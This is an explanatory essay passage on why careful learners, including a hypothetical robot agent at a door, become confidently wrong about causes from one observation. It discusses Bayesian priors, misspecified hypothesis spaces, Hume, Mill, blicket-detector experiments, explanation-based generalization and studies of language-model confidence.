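# How capable learners form confident false causal models from one example

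## Causal models, evidence and confidence

Causal learning is working out what causes what. People, animals and machines all do it, usually from many cases but sometimes from only one. With only one, even a learner that reasons well and observes closely may draw a causal conclusion, become sure of it, and be wrong.

In an invented example, an agent (a language model that acts over many steps with tools, here the camera and arm of a small robot) comes to a closed door in an office building. It presses a green button on the wall, and at that moment the door slides open. The agent concludes that the button opens the door. In fact, a timer opens the door every ten minutes, and the button is left over from an old alarm and does nothing.

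The agent has acquired a causal model, a representation of what produces what, which it can use to predict the effects of changes it has never seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that such a model can also be used to answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if things had gone differently. The agent's model implies that the door would have stayed shut if the robot had kept its arm still. This is false, but because the agent did press, it never saw the door open while the arm was still.

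A mechanism is the process by which a cause produces its effect. Here, a clock counts down, a relay closes and a motor pulls the door aside. A causal model can omit the mechanism and record only which things affect which others.

Four more terms come from Bayesian theories of learning, which treat degrees of belief as probabilities. The hypothesis space is the set of explanations the learner can consider. The prior is how probable the learner thinks an explanation is before seeing the new evidence. Buttons beside doors usually open them, so the button explanation has a much higher prior than the timer explanation. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given explanation were true. If the button works, the door is almost certain to open immediately, but if a ten-minute timer controls the door, the chance of it opening in that same second is one in 600. Bayes' rule multiplies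 each explanation's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is the probability of each explanation given the evidence.

The agent assigns a high posterior probability to the button, which is hard to fault because the button was the more likely explanation given what the agent knew. But if its hypothesis space never included a timer, no amount of evidence can make the agent believe in one.

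### Why one event fits several models

B is 1 when the button is pressed, T is 1 when the timer fires, and D is 1 when the door opens; each is 0 otherwise. The agent's model is D = B, but the true model is D = T. All three variables are 0 just before the press and 1 at the press, so both equations hold at both moments. Two other models also fit, one in which the door opens if either the button is pressed or the timer fires, and one in which it opens only if both happen.

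Sixteen rules could connect two on/off causes to an on/off effect. The episode, including the closed door beforehand, rules out twelve. The remaining four differ only in cases the agent has not seen, namely a press while the timer is still counting and a timer that runs out with nobody at the button.

A learner who notices more has more possible rules to consider. If a hum in the wall also began at the moment of the press, the hum is another candidate cause. With three candidate causes, 64 rules fit the event, and with four, 16,384 do. Most of these rules are implausible and a sensible prior discards them at once, but the event itself does not rule them out.

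More observation would help, but it may not be enough to identify the right causal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that several causal structures can fit even when a learner knows every probability exactly. Allowing for hidden common causes adds more possible structures.

### Observing and intervening

Intervening means deliberately setting one thing and watching the result, rather than only observing. Under the Stanford entry's stricter definition, an intervention overrides whatever normally determines a variable and leaves every other causal relation unchanged. In the entry's example, the flame in a gas grill normally depends on the gas and the igniter. Someone who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match sets the flame another way. The meat cooks according to the new flame, and the gas knob stays where it was.

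The same entry gives a numerical example of the difference. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine; on other days each chance is 10%. The bananas don't affect her migraines. But because she eats them more often when her potassium is low, an observer will find migraines on about 65% of banana days and about 12% of other days. If a coin toss decides whether she eats one, eating a banana no longer indicates low potassium, and migraines will occur on 26% of days with or without a banana.

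The agent pressed the button on purpose but never tried waiting without a press, so it ran only half an experiment. Deliberate presses can also mislead if the agent times them by something that predicts the opening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this problem with a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm. If an experimenter sets the needle by hand but always matches it to the air pressure, the needle's position will still correlate with storms. Similarly, if people gather at the door because they know its timetable, an agent that presses whenever they gather could see the door open after each of a hundred presses.

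An intervention can also change the effect without going through the suspected cause. In the entry's example, a drug does nothing, but patients recover because the act of being given a drug helps them. In the door example, the robot might have to roll onto a pressure mat under the button, and the mat might be what opens the door. A clean intervention changes the effect, if at all, only through the suspected cause.

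### Hume and Mill on the single instance

People constantly learn causes from single events and are often right, even though a single event looks close to worthless as evidence. David Hume took up this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) because it threatened his own theory that beliefs about causes come from custom. In this theory, the mind meets one thing after another many times, until it passes from the first to the second without thinking. For example, when a traveller stops at a river, the idea of sinking comes to him without his recalling the drownings he has heard of.

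A habit cannot form from one instance, yet Hume granted that we can learn a particular cause "merely by one experiment", provided we make it with judgment and after "a careful removal of all foreign and superfluous circumstances". He explained that many millions of earlier experiences have already convinced us that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects, and that our confidence in this principle makes us confident in the new conclusion.

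This is a good answer, and it also explains how the agent at the door can be so sure. The principle is probably true. It guarantees that whatever opened the door would open it again in the same circumstances, but it doesn't help the agent decide which circumstance mattered. The agent mistakes certainty about the principle for certainty about the button. It failed to remove the other possible causes, and it could hardly have removed a timer that it did not know about.

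A century later, Mill asked in *A System of Logic* why one instance is sometimes sufficient "for a complete induction" when thousands sometimes count for so little. When a chemist announces the properties of a newly discovered substance, everybody accepts from one instance that they hold for all of it. Anyone who asks for a repetition doubts only whether the chemist did the experiment properly. By contrast, even if every crow on record were black, one trustworthy witness who had caught a grey one in unexplored country would outweigh all those records. Mill wrote that whoever could explain this difference had solved the problem of induction.

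Europeans were wrong to conclude that all swans are white, but Mill thought they were right to keep disbelieving Pliny's report of men with heads below their shoulders, because it is more credible that birds vary in colour than that men vary in the position of their organs. So a learner's knowledge of what tends to vary within a kind of thing can matter more than the number of cases. A single example is better evidence about a pure substance, whose samples are very much alike, than about doors with buttons next to them, which vary more.

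Mill also noticed that the absence of counterexamples is evidence only if we would have known of any that existed. The agent has never seen this door open without a press, but it has been standing there for only eight seconds, so it plainly fails this condition.

### Three errors that look alike

Mill held that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and that "the only difficulty is, to find what description". A learner can get the description wrong in several ways, and a single success at the door is not enough to distinguish them.

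The agent in the example attributes the timer's effect to the button. It would discover the mistake if it stood still for ten minutes.

In another building, the button rings a bell in a guard's room and the guard opens the door. The agent believes that the button powers a motor. It is right that pressing the button causes the door to open, but wrong about how. Its predictions will hold only while the guard is there to open the door.

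In a third building, the button does power the motor. The agent is right about this door but wrongly concludes that green buttons open doors in general, and it sets off the fire alarm when it presses the next one. This error is hard to guard against because every causal model takes some conditions for granted, just as the equations for the gas grill assume that there is oxygen. A learner who has seen only one case doesn't know which conditions happened to hold.

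Waiting by the door exposes the wrong cause but not the other two errors, and going to the next door shows nothing about the guard. A correct prediction is also weak evidence that the learner's causal model is correct. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated laboratory, where they study crystals that obey hidden equations and then predict the resonance frequency of a new crystal. With six variables and only recorded measurements, GPT-5.2-high predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of tasks, but its map of which property affects which scored 0.471, where 1 means the map has every causal arrow and no false ones. Part of that gap is expected, because an agent can predict the frequency without knowing how all the other properties affect one another.

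### Three signs of confidence

The probability a learner states, the choices it makes, and whether it has stopped investigating all indicate how sure it is, but they often conflict.

A stated probability is the easiest measure of confidence to collect. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a typical method, in which a model sees its earlier answer and picks one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that in four language models, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern. Once calibrated, the probabilities that a model computes for its own output words tracked correctness more closely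 than stated confidence did. When a language model says it is ninety per cent sure, it may therefore be reporting something like readiness to commit to its answer.

Choices depend on stakes as well as belief. If an open door has value g to the agent and pressing the button takes effort c, in the same units, pressing is worthwhile whenever the probability that the button works exceeds c/g. Pressing takes almost no effort, so an agent that gives the button a 5% chance of working will still press it, and an observer may mistake this for confidence. Wording can also affect choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability at which a model switches from one action to another. This switching point moved in weaker models when the same decision was reworded, but the effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

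A learner may stop investigating because it considers the question settled, in which case it will not discover any mistake it has made. It may also stop because it has run out of time or because no further result could change what it does, so stopping is not a sure sign of false confidence. In the crystal laboratory, successful and failed runs both left about half of the permitted experiments unused. The agents in the failed runs stopped too soon, with hypotheses that contradicted their own data.

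Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found the opposite fault, in which models keep using a search tool after judging its results useless. They gave seven models a search tool that had silently broken. The models whose judgments they recorded called its results useless 97–100% of the time, yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions. It got 114 right when made to answer there, but answered only one on its own. The models weren't simply expecting further searches to help. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own stated probabilities favoured answering. Most of the models in the study are small, and Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, did partly base its stopping on the evidence without being prompted. Still, whether an agent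 keeps searching may not show how much doubt it has.

The clearest case of a confident false model is one in which the learner states a high probability that the model is true, acts on it when a mistake would have serious consequences, and has stopped looking for more evidence.

### Capable and observant

Here, a "capable" learner reasons well and an "observant" one perceives fine detail. *Lost in Perception* (2026) distinguishes perception, which identifies what is in a diagram and how it is arranged, from reasoning, which derives an answer from that. Errors in perception carry into reasoning, so a model that misidentifies one element of a physics diagram builds its explanation on a false premise and ends with a wrong number.

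*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The models did best on mathematics and symbol-handling (98%) and worst on vision (83%). People showed the reverse order on a larger pool of such questions, scoring 76% on mathematics and symbol-handling and 84% on vision. Longer thinking helped the models little with vision. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on a strict test of consistency fell by 42.4 percentage points in mathematics and by 3.1 in vision.

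Tasks that require repeated looking, such as following one rope through a tangle, produced a much wider gap in July 2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 10.6% for GPT-5.5, 3.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 96.1% for three human participants. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models released since, does well on simpler pictures, scoring 90.2% by the strict measure on the vision part of Humanity's First Exam.

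Inferring a hidden timer falls between perception and abstract reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles and attributes 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Another 41% were failures to infer something that the picture did not contain, such as a hidden quantity or an earlier event. A timer inside a wall has to be inferred in the same way. Even a learner with excellent perception can detect only its traces, perhaps a faint click or a timetable pinned up down the corridor, and still has to think of a timer. That learner will also notice other details, such as the hum, the flicker of a lamp and the exact shade of green on the button.

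## When one observation is enough

Many rules fit any single event, but prior knowledge usually lets people discard nearly all of them without thinking. If that knowledge is correct, they can soundly infer a cause from one observation. A small calculation shows how much of their confidence comes from the event and how much from the knowledge.

### One object on a detector

A blicket detector is a box that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it to study causal inference in children. Blickets look like other objects, so a learner can recognise one only by its effect on the box. If an object lights up the box once, how sure should a learner be that it is a blicket?

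In symbols, Bayes' rule is

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

where h is an explanation and d is the evidence. P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is the likelihood and P(h | d) is the posterior. The sum runs over every explanation in the hypothesis space, including h itself.

The two explanations here are that the object is a blicket and that it isn't. Suppose the prior probability of a blicket is 1/3, blickets always light the box, and a loose wire lights it on 1% of trials whatever is on it. After the box lights once, the probability that the object is a blicket is 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.01), or about 0.98.

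So one trial takes the learner from 33% to 98% with no mistake in the reasoning. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Prior that the object is a blicket | Chance that the box lights by itself | Posterior after the box lights once |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | about 0.5 |
| anything above 0 | 0 | 1 |

The learner sees the same thing in every row, so the differences in confidence come entirely from the assumptions. In the last row, the learner assumes the box never lights by itself, so one trial makes the learner certain that the object is a blicket, even if only one object in a million is.

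The learner needs evidence for the 1% figure. If it doesn't know how often the box lights by itself and treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the expected rate is one half and the posterior is only 0.5. After n trials in which the empty box stays dark, the expected rate falls to 1/(n + 2), so it takes 98 dark trials to bring it down to 1%. Being 98% confident after one observation of the box lighting therefore depends on those 98 earlier trials, or on someone's report of them.

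The assumption that blickets always work matters much less when the box lights up than when it stays dark. If the learner thinks that a blicket might have any strength between 0 and 1, the posterior after the box lights up drops only from 0.98 to 0.96. One dark trial proves that the object is not a blicket if blickets always work, but lowers the probability only from 0.33 to 0.20 if their strength is unknown.

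In *Theory-Based Causal Inference*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2002) tested whether adults take base rates into account in this way. They told participants about "super pencils" and a machine that detects them. Each participant first saw 12 objects placed on the detector, of which 2 set it off in one condition and 10 in the other. Then two new objects from the same pile set it off together, and after that the first of them set it off alone.

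If the detector responds only to super pencils, at least one of the two new objects must be one. Bayes' rule then gives each a probability of 1/(2 − p), where p is the base rate. This raises the probability from 0.17 to 0.55 when super pencils are rare, but only from 0.83 to 0.86 when they are common. Participants' ratings also rose more in the rare condition. Once the first object had set off the detector alone, every participant was 100% sure it was a super pencil, as in the last row of the table. The average rating of the second object returned to its starting level, which was low in the rare condition and high in the common one. The two groups had seen the same evidence about that object, but they reasonably disagreed about it because of the 12 objects they had seen before.

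Participants could have reached these answers without weighing probabilities, by deducing what they could and using the base rate for the rest. So Tenenbaum and Griffiths ran a version in which deduction could not determine the status of any single object. Objects 1 and 2 set off the detector together, then objects 1 and 3 did, and no object was tested alone. When super pencils are rare, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.88 that object 1 is one, and 0.27 for each of the others. Participants' ratings were close to these values. They rated object 1 as probable but not certain, and the other two above the base rate but below one half.

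### What a causal theory supplies

The detector problem comes with a list of possible explanations. Usually the learner has to produce that list as well as the priors. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, argue that people do this with a causal theory, meaning abstract knowledge of how causes work in some domain.

Their opening example is Edmond Halley. In 1695 he was computing comet orbits for Newton's *Principia* when he noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had taken very similar paths, about 76 years apart. Newton had shown that a comet's orbit must be a parabola, a hyperbola or an ellipse. The two main explanations were that three comets had each passed once on a parabola, or that one comet had passed three times on an ellipse. Three unrelated comets would have matched so well only by coincidence, and Halley thought a single comet "highly probable,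 not to say demonstrative". He predicted that it would return in 1758, and it did.

Nobody had yet observed a comet on an elliptical orbit, and Halley could consider one only because Newton's theory allowed it. He had three sightings, which is far too few for an ordinary statistical test. Without the theory, he would have had only their dates and a resemblance between them.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum divide a causal theory into three parts. The first is an ontology, which lists the kinds of things that exist and the properties they can have. The second is which causal relations are plausible, and even young children have expectations about this. Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite work by Thomas Shultz in which children thought a lamp was more likely than a fan to make a spot of light, and a fan more likely than a tuning fork to blow out a candle. The third is the functional form, or how the effect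 depends on its causes, for instance whether any one of them is enough or all must be present.

The paper illustrates how these parts shrink the problem with an experiment in which researchers inject mice with chemicals and check which genes become active. The ontology contains chemicals, genes and mice. An injection may activate a gene, but genes don't cause injections and one injection doesn't cause another. With two chemicals and two genes, these restrictions leave 16 possible causal structures. Without them, there would be 543, even with causal loops forbidden.

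Griffiths and Tenenbaum use a functional form called the noisy-OR. Each cause has an independent chance of producing the effect, and the effect fails to occur only if every cause fails. If the background produces the effect with probability w₀ and the candidate cause produces it with probability w₁, then the effect has probability w₀ when the candidate is absent and 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁) when it is present. For the blicket detector, w₀ = 0.01 and w₁ = 1.

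The same process narrows the four rules that were still possible after the robot pressed the button at the office door. Assuming an OR form eliminates the rule that the door needs both the button and the timer. If the robot's ontology contains no timers, two more rules are eliminated, leaving only the rule that the button opens the door. The robot reasons correctly to this conclusion, but it starts from a faulty theory. Griffiths and Tenenbaum warn that such a learner may form false beliefs about a new system even after extensive experience.

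A learner needs less evidence when its theory rules out more possibilities. According to Griffiths and Tenenbaum, people typically need tens of trials to become confident about the effect of an unfamiliar chemical, a handful for a simple machine, and only one for a collision between two objects. Albert Michotte studied collisions in his classic work on perception. When a moving ball stops beside a stationary ball and the second one moves off, people see the first as the cause, but only if there is almost no gap in space or time.

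An experiment that Tenenbaum and Griffiths analysed suggests that people do something cleverer than treat anything near and recent as a cause. Participants watched a heavy block fall onto a long beam on a screen. After a delay, a trap door at one end of the beam popped open and a ball flew out. The experimenters had explained that the impact might have jarred a latch loose, and participants judged how likely it was that the block had opened the door.

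Ratings fell with distance and with delay, as the crude rule predicts. But as the delay grew, blocks that landed close to the door lost their advantage over distant ones and were eventually rated lower. A simple physical model explains why. A block that lands close shakes the latch hard and should open the door quickly, so a long delay is strong evidence against it, whereas the weak vibration from a distant block might take a while to work. A model in which belief fades with distance and delay could not reproduce the reversal. Because the participants had a rough idea of the mechanism, they could use the timing of one event as evidence.

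### Expecting few causes, and strong ones

Learners also meet systems about which they know nothing in particular. Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, propose that people then fall back on "sparse and strong" priors, which means that they expect few causes and expect each of them to be powerful. For a background cause and a candidate cause that might both produce an effect, the prior is proportional to

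e^(−αw₀ − α(1 − w₁)) + e^(−α(1 − w₀) − αw₁)

The first term is largest when the candidate has full strength and the background has none, and the second is largest when the reverse is true. The number α sets how strong the preference for these two cases is. At α = 0, every combination of strengths is equally probable. The researchers used α = 5.

The sparse and strong prior speeds up learning. Suppose a learner sees the effect fail to occur once without the candidate cause and then occur once with it. The candidate's expected strength rises from 0.5 to 0.58 under a uniform prior, and to 0.73 under the sparse and strong prior. Most of the rise to 0.73 depends on the case without the candidate, which makes the background an unlikely source of the effect. If the learner sees only the case with the candidate, the sparse and strong prior raises the expected strength only from 0.50 to 0.52, because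 a strong background would explain the effect equally well.

Lu and colleagues defend the prior for few, strong causes on practical grounds, without claiming that the world is really like that. They argue that people have limited mental capacity and learn a few strong causes more easily than many weak ones, so their experience of causes will be biased in that direction whatever the world is like. This reasonably explains why people might have such a prior, but it gives no reason to trust the prior in a world of many weak causes. The researchers point out that enough data will eventually outweigh it, but one event provides very little data.

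In the first experiment, 74 undergraduates saw samples of DNA, some exposed to a protein and some not, and estimated in how many of 100 new strands the protein would switch a gene on or off. When the data were matched, the students rated proteins that switched a gene off as stronger than proteins that switched one on. Sparse and strong priors predict asymmetries between producing and preventing an effect, but a uniform prior does not.

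Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, measured people's priors without first assuming their shape. Their method, iterated learning, uses each person's answers to generate the data they see next. Someone who estimates the background strength at 60 in 100 and the protein's strength at 80 will next see random data from a system with those strengths. Over several rounds, the starting numbers stop affecting the answers, which come to reflect what the person believed beforehand. This follows mathematically if each answer is a random draw from the person's posterior. If people give their single best guess instead, the method may exaggerate their priors.

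Each of the study's 432 participants went through four such chains of 12 rounds. In the last round, the average expected strength of the protein was between 79 and 81 in 100, whether the chain had started at 30 or at 70, and whether the protein switched genes on or off. The answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 33 points. They clustered where the protein was strong, even when the background was strong too, so participants expected strong causes but not especially few of them. Combinations in which both strengths were close to 0 or 1 were also more common than neighbouring ones, which suggests people expect causes to be nearly deterministic.

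A second experiment, also with 432 people, collected 24 judgments on each of 810 data sets. For causes that produce an effect, predictions from the measured priors correlated at 0.90 with the average judgments, compared with 0.88 for a uniform prior and 0.67 for the sparse and strong prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were closer, at 0.91, 0.87 and 0.87 respectively. Yeung and Griffiths found that an α of 0.5 fitted best, and the sparse and strong prior is almost uniform at that value, which counts fairly strongly against the "sparse" half of the proposal.

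The results gave more support to the "strong" half. Another 360 people worked through stories about super pencils, allergy medicines, music that makes dogs wag their tails, and psychics who try to make molecules emit light. In all four, participants tended to expect the candidate cause to be strong. This tendency was most extreme for the pencils. For the psychics, some answers also clustered around the middle of the scale.

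These numbers may not carry over to everyday life. An experimenter chose each candidate cause and asked about it, which is a reason to think it might do something, whereas nobody has singled out the hum in the wall. The study also provides weaker evidence about the chance that the effect happens by itself, the number that mattered most at the detector. After 12 rounds, answers about this chance still depended on where the chain had started, with averages of about 40 and 59 for proteins that switch genes on.

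Expecting determinism helps when the system is deterministic. In *Successful structure learning from observational data*, Rothe, Deverett and colleagues (2018) found that people can work out a causal structure from observation alone if the system is deterministic or if each pattern of events starts from a single root cause. People did poorly when neither condition held.

### Generalising by proof

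In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers built a more extreme version of theory-driven learning. Most learning programs of the time looked for what many examples had in common. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) described a method that needs only one example, because the program proves why the example works and keeps whatever the proof used.

The program needs four inputs: a definition of the concept to learn, one example, a domain theory of rules and facts, and a requirement that the result use only features that are easy to check. In the illustration, the concept is when it is safe to stack one object on another. The definition says stacking is safe if the lower object is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. The example is a red box on a blue end table. The domain theory includes the rules that weight is volume times density and that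 an end table weighs 5 units unless there is other information.

The program first proves that this box is safe on this table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so it weighs 0.1, which is less than 5. The program then works backwards through the proof to find the most general conditions under which the same steps would hold. It concludes that any object whose volume times density is below 5 is safe on any end table. The proof doesn't use the colours or owners of the two objects, so the general rule leaves them out.

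Mill thought that the difficulty in generalising from a case was finding the right description of it, and here the program gets that description from the proof. But the example supplies no evidence. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the program only makes explicit what was already implicit in its knowledge, and that in principle it could do without examples. An example helps it select which consequences to derive. In chess, for instance, the best strategy follows from the rules, but no player can derive all of it, so it helps to see which positions come up. At the blicket detector, by contrast, the learner finds out from the light something it could not have deduced.

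The conclusion is therefore only as good as the domain theory. The stacking rule relies on the default weight, so it would classify a four-unit parcel as safe to stack on a doll's-house end table. Mitchell and colleagues discuss three ways a theory can fall short. It may be incomplete, like theories of the stock market, which can suggest that a company's cash matters and its president's middle initial doesn't, but can't prove that a share will double. It may be correct but too laborious to use, as quantum physics would be for stacking boxes. Or it may be inconsistent, like the theory in their own example, which can give an end table two different weights if the table's density and volume are known. They thought it unrealistic to assume a sufficient theory for most real tasks.

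DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, give an example of a plausible theory that generalises too far. An earlier program had learned to recognise cups partly by proving that a person can lift them, using a rule drawn from suitcases that a handle makes an object liftable. Under this theory, a cup with a suitcase handle over the top, like a small pail, counts as a good cup, even though the hand holding it gets in the way of drinking. Each step of the proof is reasonable, but the theory leaves out how lifting and drinking interfere with each other. A program that checked every such interaction would be far too slow, so DeJong and Mooney propose using the simpler theory and repairing it after a failure. The old proof helps with the repair because it shows which step put the handle over the top.

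They also consider programs that learn by watching an expert, who may take unnecessary steps. If the expert makes the glass for a light bulb wastefully, the program should recognise this and substitute a better method, which it can do only if its theory already contains one.

*Schema Acquisition from One Example* reports experiments in which people learned the general form of a plan from a single story, and what they learned matched the predictions of explanation-based learning. This is probably easier with stories than in life, because the teller has usually selected the events that matter.

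A program of this kind would also have been wrong about what opened the office door. Given the rule that pressing a button beside a door opens the door, the program would have produced a valid proof that the press opened it, along with a general rule about buttons.

### Conditions for a justified conclusion

Bayes' rule gives an exact test of whether one observation is enough. A learner may be confident to degree q in an explanation h if

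P(h) / P(not h) × P(d | h) / P(d | not h) ≥ q / (1 − q)

The first factor is the prior odds, and the second is how many times more probable the event is if h is true than if h is false. For 98% confidence, the right-hand side is 49. With a prior of 1/3, the event must be 98 times as probable if h is true as if it is false. With a prior of 1 in 100, it must be 4,851 times as probable, so a box that lights for every blicket can light by itself in no more than about one in 4,850 trials.

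"Not h" covers every rival explanation, each weighted by its prior probability. Even a very surprising event can therefore be too little evidence for h if a plausible rival would also have produced it. When two pencils go on the detector together, its response is strong evidence that at least one of them works but doesn't show which, so it helps to change one thing at a time.

A learner can pass this test with the wrong probabilities, so those probabilities must also be accurate. Suppose a learner tries 3,000 objects, 1,000 of them blickets, once each on a box that it believes lights by itself 1% of the time. If that belief is correct, the box lights for all the blickets and 20 of the other objects, and when the learner says it is "98% sure" that an object is a blicket, it is right 98% of the time. If the box really lights by itself half the time, it also lights for 1,000 of the other objects.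 The learner still says "98% sure" each time the box lights but is right only half the time. A hypothesis space that omits the true explanation can produce the same false confidence.

Extending the conclusion to other objects also requires assuming that they are alike in the relevant way. This assumption fails for blickets, which by design can look the same as objects that do nothing.

Even a learner that meets all these conditions will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the robot had thought of the timer and given it a prior of 1%, against 50% for the button. The timer had a 1 in 600 chance of firing at the moment of the press, so the odds after the event would have been 30,000 to 1 in favour of the button. The robot would still have been wrong about this door, even if those priors were right for office doors in general.

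## Why a careful reasoner can be confident and wrong

Even a reasoner with sound priors can be confidently wrong through bad luck, but other confident errors are more predictable. The most basic happens when the learner never thinks of the true explanation.

### A missing explanation

Suppose someone puts an object on a blicket detector and the detector lights up. There are three possible explanations. The object may be a blicket, which always lights the detector. A hidden operator may be switching the detector on in half of all trials, regardless of what is on it. Or neither is true, and a loose wire lights the detector on 1% of trials.

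| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior if the learner never thinks of an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object is a blicket | 0.30 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| A hidden operator | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.14 | none |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Posterior probabilities must add up to one, so when the learner leaves out an explanation, that explanation's share goes to the others, and nearly all of it goes to the most probable one. The learner then puts the chance that the object is not a blicket at 2% when it should be 16%. It can't detect the error from the event, because a blicket would also have lit the box.

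In this kind of research, the experimenter often controls the effect without participants knowing. In one experiment in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues, 2014), a toy helicopter lit up when the experimenter put certain blocks in a bin. She was secretly pressing a button, but participants got a strong impression that the blocks made the toy light up.

A second trial may not help. Suppose an operator really lit the box the first time and leaves it dark the next. A blicket would have lit it again, so a learner that never considered an operator goes from 98% confidence in one false explanation to 100% confidence in another, that the loose wire lit the box on the first trial. A learner that had considered an operator would now give that explanation, the true one, a probability of 81%.

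Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth is not in its hypothesis space. Misspecification is usually a worse problem than a poor prior because, as *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out in its review of ways to handle it, the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate.

A learner could reserve some probability for explanations it hasn't thought of. If it reserves 0.10 and assumes that an unknown cause would light the box half the time, its posterior for the object is 0.84, the same as if it had thought of the operator. But "half the time" is a guess, because nobody knows how probable an event is under an explanation that nobody has described. Guesses from 0 to 1 give posteriors for the object from 0.98 down to 0.74. The learner therefore learns that the posterior is at most 0.98, but not what other explanations to look for.

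### Confidence that grows faster than accuracy

With a misspecified hypothesis space, a large amount of data can make a learner more confident without making it more accurate. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, demonstrate this with a fair coin. The learner considers only two explanations, that the coin lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time, and gives each a prior of one half. Both are wrong by the same amount. After x heads in n tosses, the odds in favour of the 40% explanation are

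(0.4 / 0.6)^(2x − n)

The exponent is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% explanation by 1.5, so a surplus of 12 heads makes the learner more than 99% sure of it. One toss takes the learner only from 50% to 60% sure. But the surplus of heads or tails tends to grow with the square root of the number of tosses, and the learner treats all of it as evidence. The chance that the learner is more than 99% sure of one of the two wrong explanations is 73% after 1,000 tosses and 99% after a million.

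If a fair coin lands heads 506 times in 1,000, this learner is 99% sure that it is a 60% coin, even though a 60% coin should produce about 600 heads and 506 is six standard deviations below that. The learner could discover the poor fit by checking the explanation it favors against the data, as Yang and Zhu note that biologists often do. The posterior doesn't include this check because it only compares the explanations with each other. After a single event, though, the check would probably find nothing wrong.

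The problem also arises when one explanation is better than the other. If the learner compares 42% with 60%, the first is closer to the truth, and the learner eventually favors it. But after 1,000 tosses, there is still a 14.8% chance that the learner is more than 99% sure of the worse explanation, and this chance stays above 1% from 36 tosses to 11,611. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable".

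Yang and Zhu's interest in coins comes from biology, where researchers use Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees and often get posterior probabilities close to 100%, even for trees that contradict one another. They simulated DNA sequences from four species and analysed them with a slightly wrong model, which assumed that every site evolves at the same average rate. With 10,000 sites, the true tree received a posterior below 1% in a quarter of the simulations, and a wrong tree received more than 99% in about a sixth of them.

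These results depend on the rival explanations being wrong in different directions and by similar amounts. When the coin learner compares 40% with 42%, the learner easily identifies the better explanation. More generally, *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) explains that a large enough sample will concentrate the posterior on whichever wrong model is closest to the truth, although that model may still be a poor guide to what would happen if someone intervened. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a worse case with infinitely many models, in which the posterior stays on bad models forever and only moves from one bad model to another.

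A learner that acts on its beliefs has a further difficulty, because its actions determine what evidence it sees. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an agent with two options. She believes that one pays off 75% of the time and the other 50%, but she doesn't know which is which. Both actually pay off 50% of the time. If she keeps choosing the first option, it pays off half the time, so she becomes convinced that it is the worse one and switches. The same thing happens with the second option, so she switches back. She keeps switching forever, because both of her explanations allow for wins and losses, and so no result rules either one out.

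Their other examples show that whether an agent discovers its model is false depends on how the model leads it to act. A colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras without considering that people might breed them. The number of snakes goes up, which his model cannot explain, so he has to revise it. Members of an invented tribe perform a ritual every morning to make the sun rise. Because they believe they must never skip it, they never see what would happen if they did.

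Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent who knows that her list may be incomplete. She estimates how likely each action is to surprise her and how valuable a surprise would be, without knowing what it would consist of. This gives her a reason to explore, but mainly when her familiar options look poor, so an agent whose false model is working well would have little reason to question it.

### Many details and few events

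An observant learner is less likely to overlook the true cause, which gives it some protection against misspecification. But it also has more candidate causes to divide its belief among.

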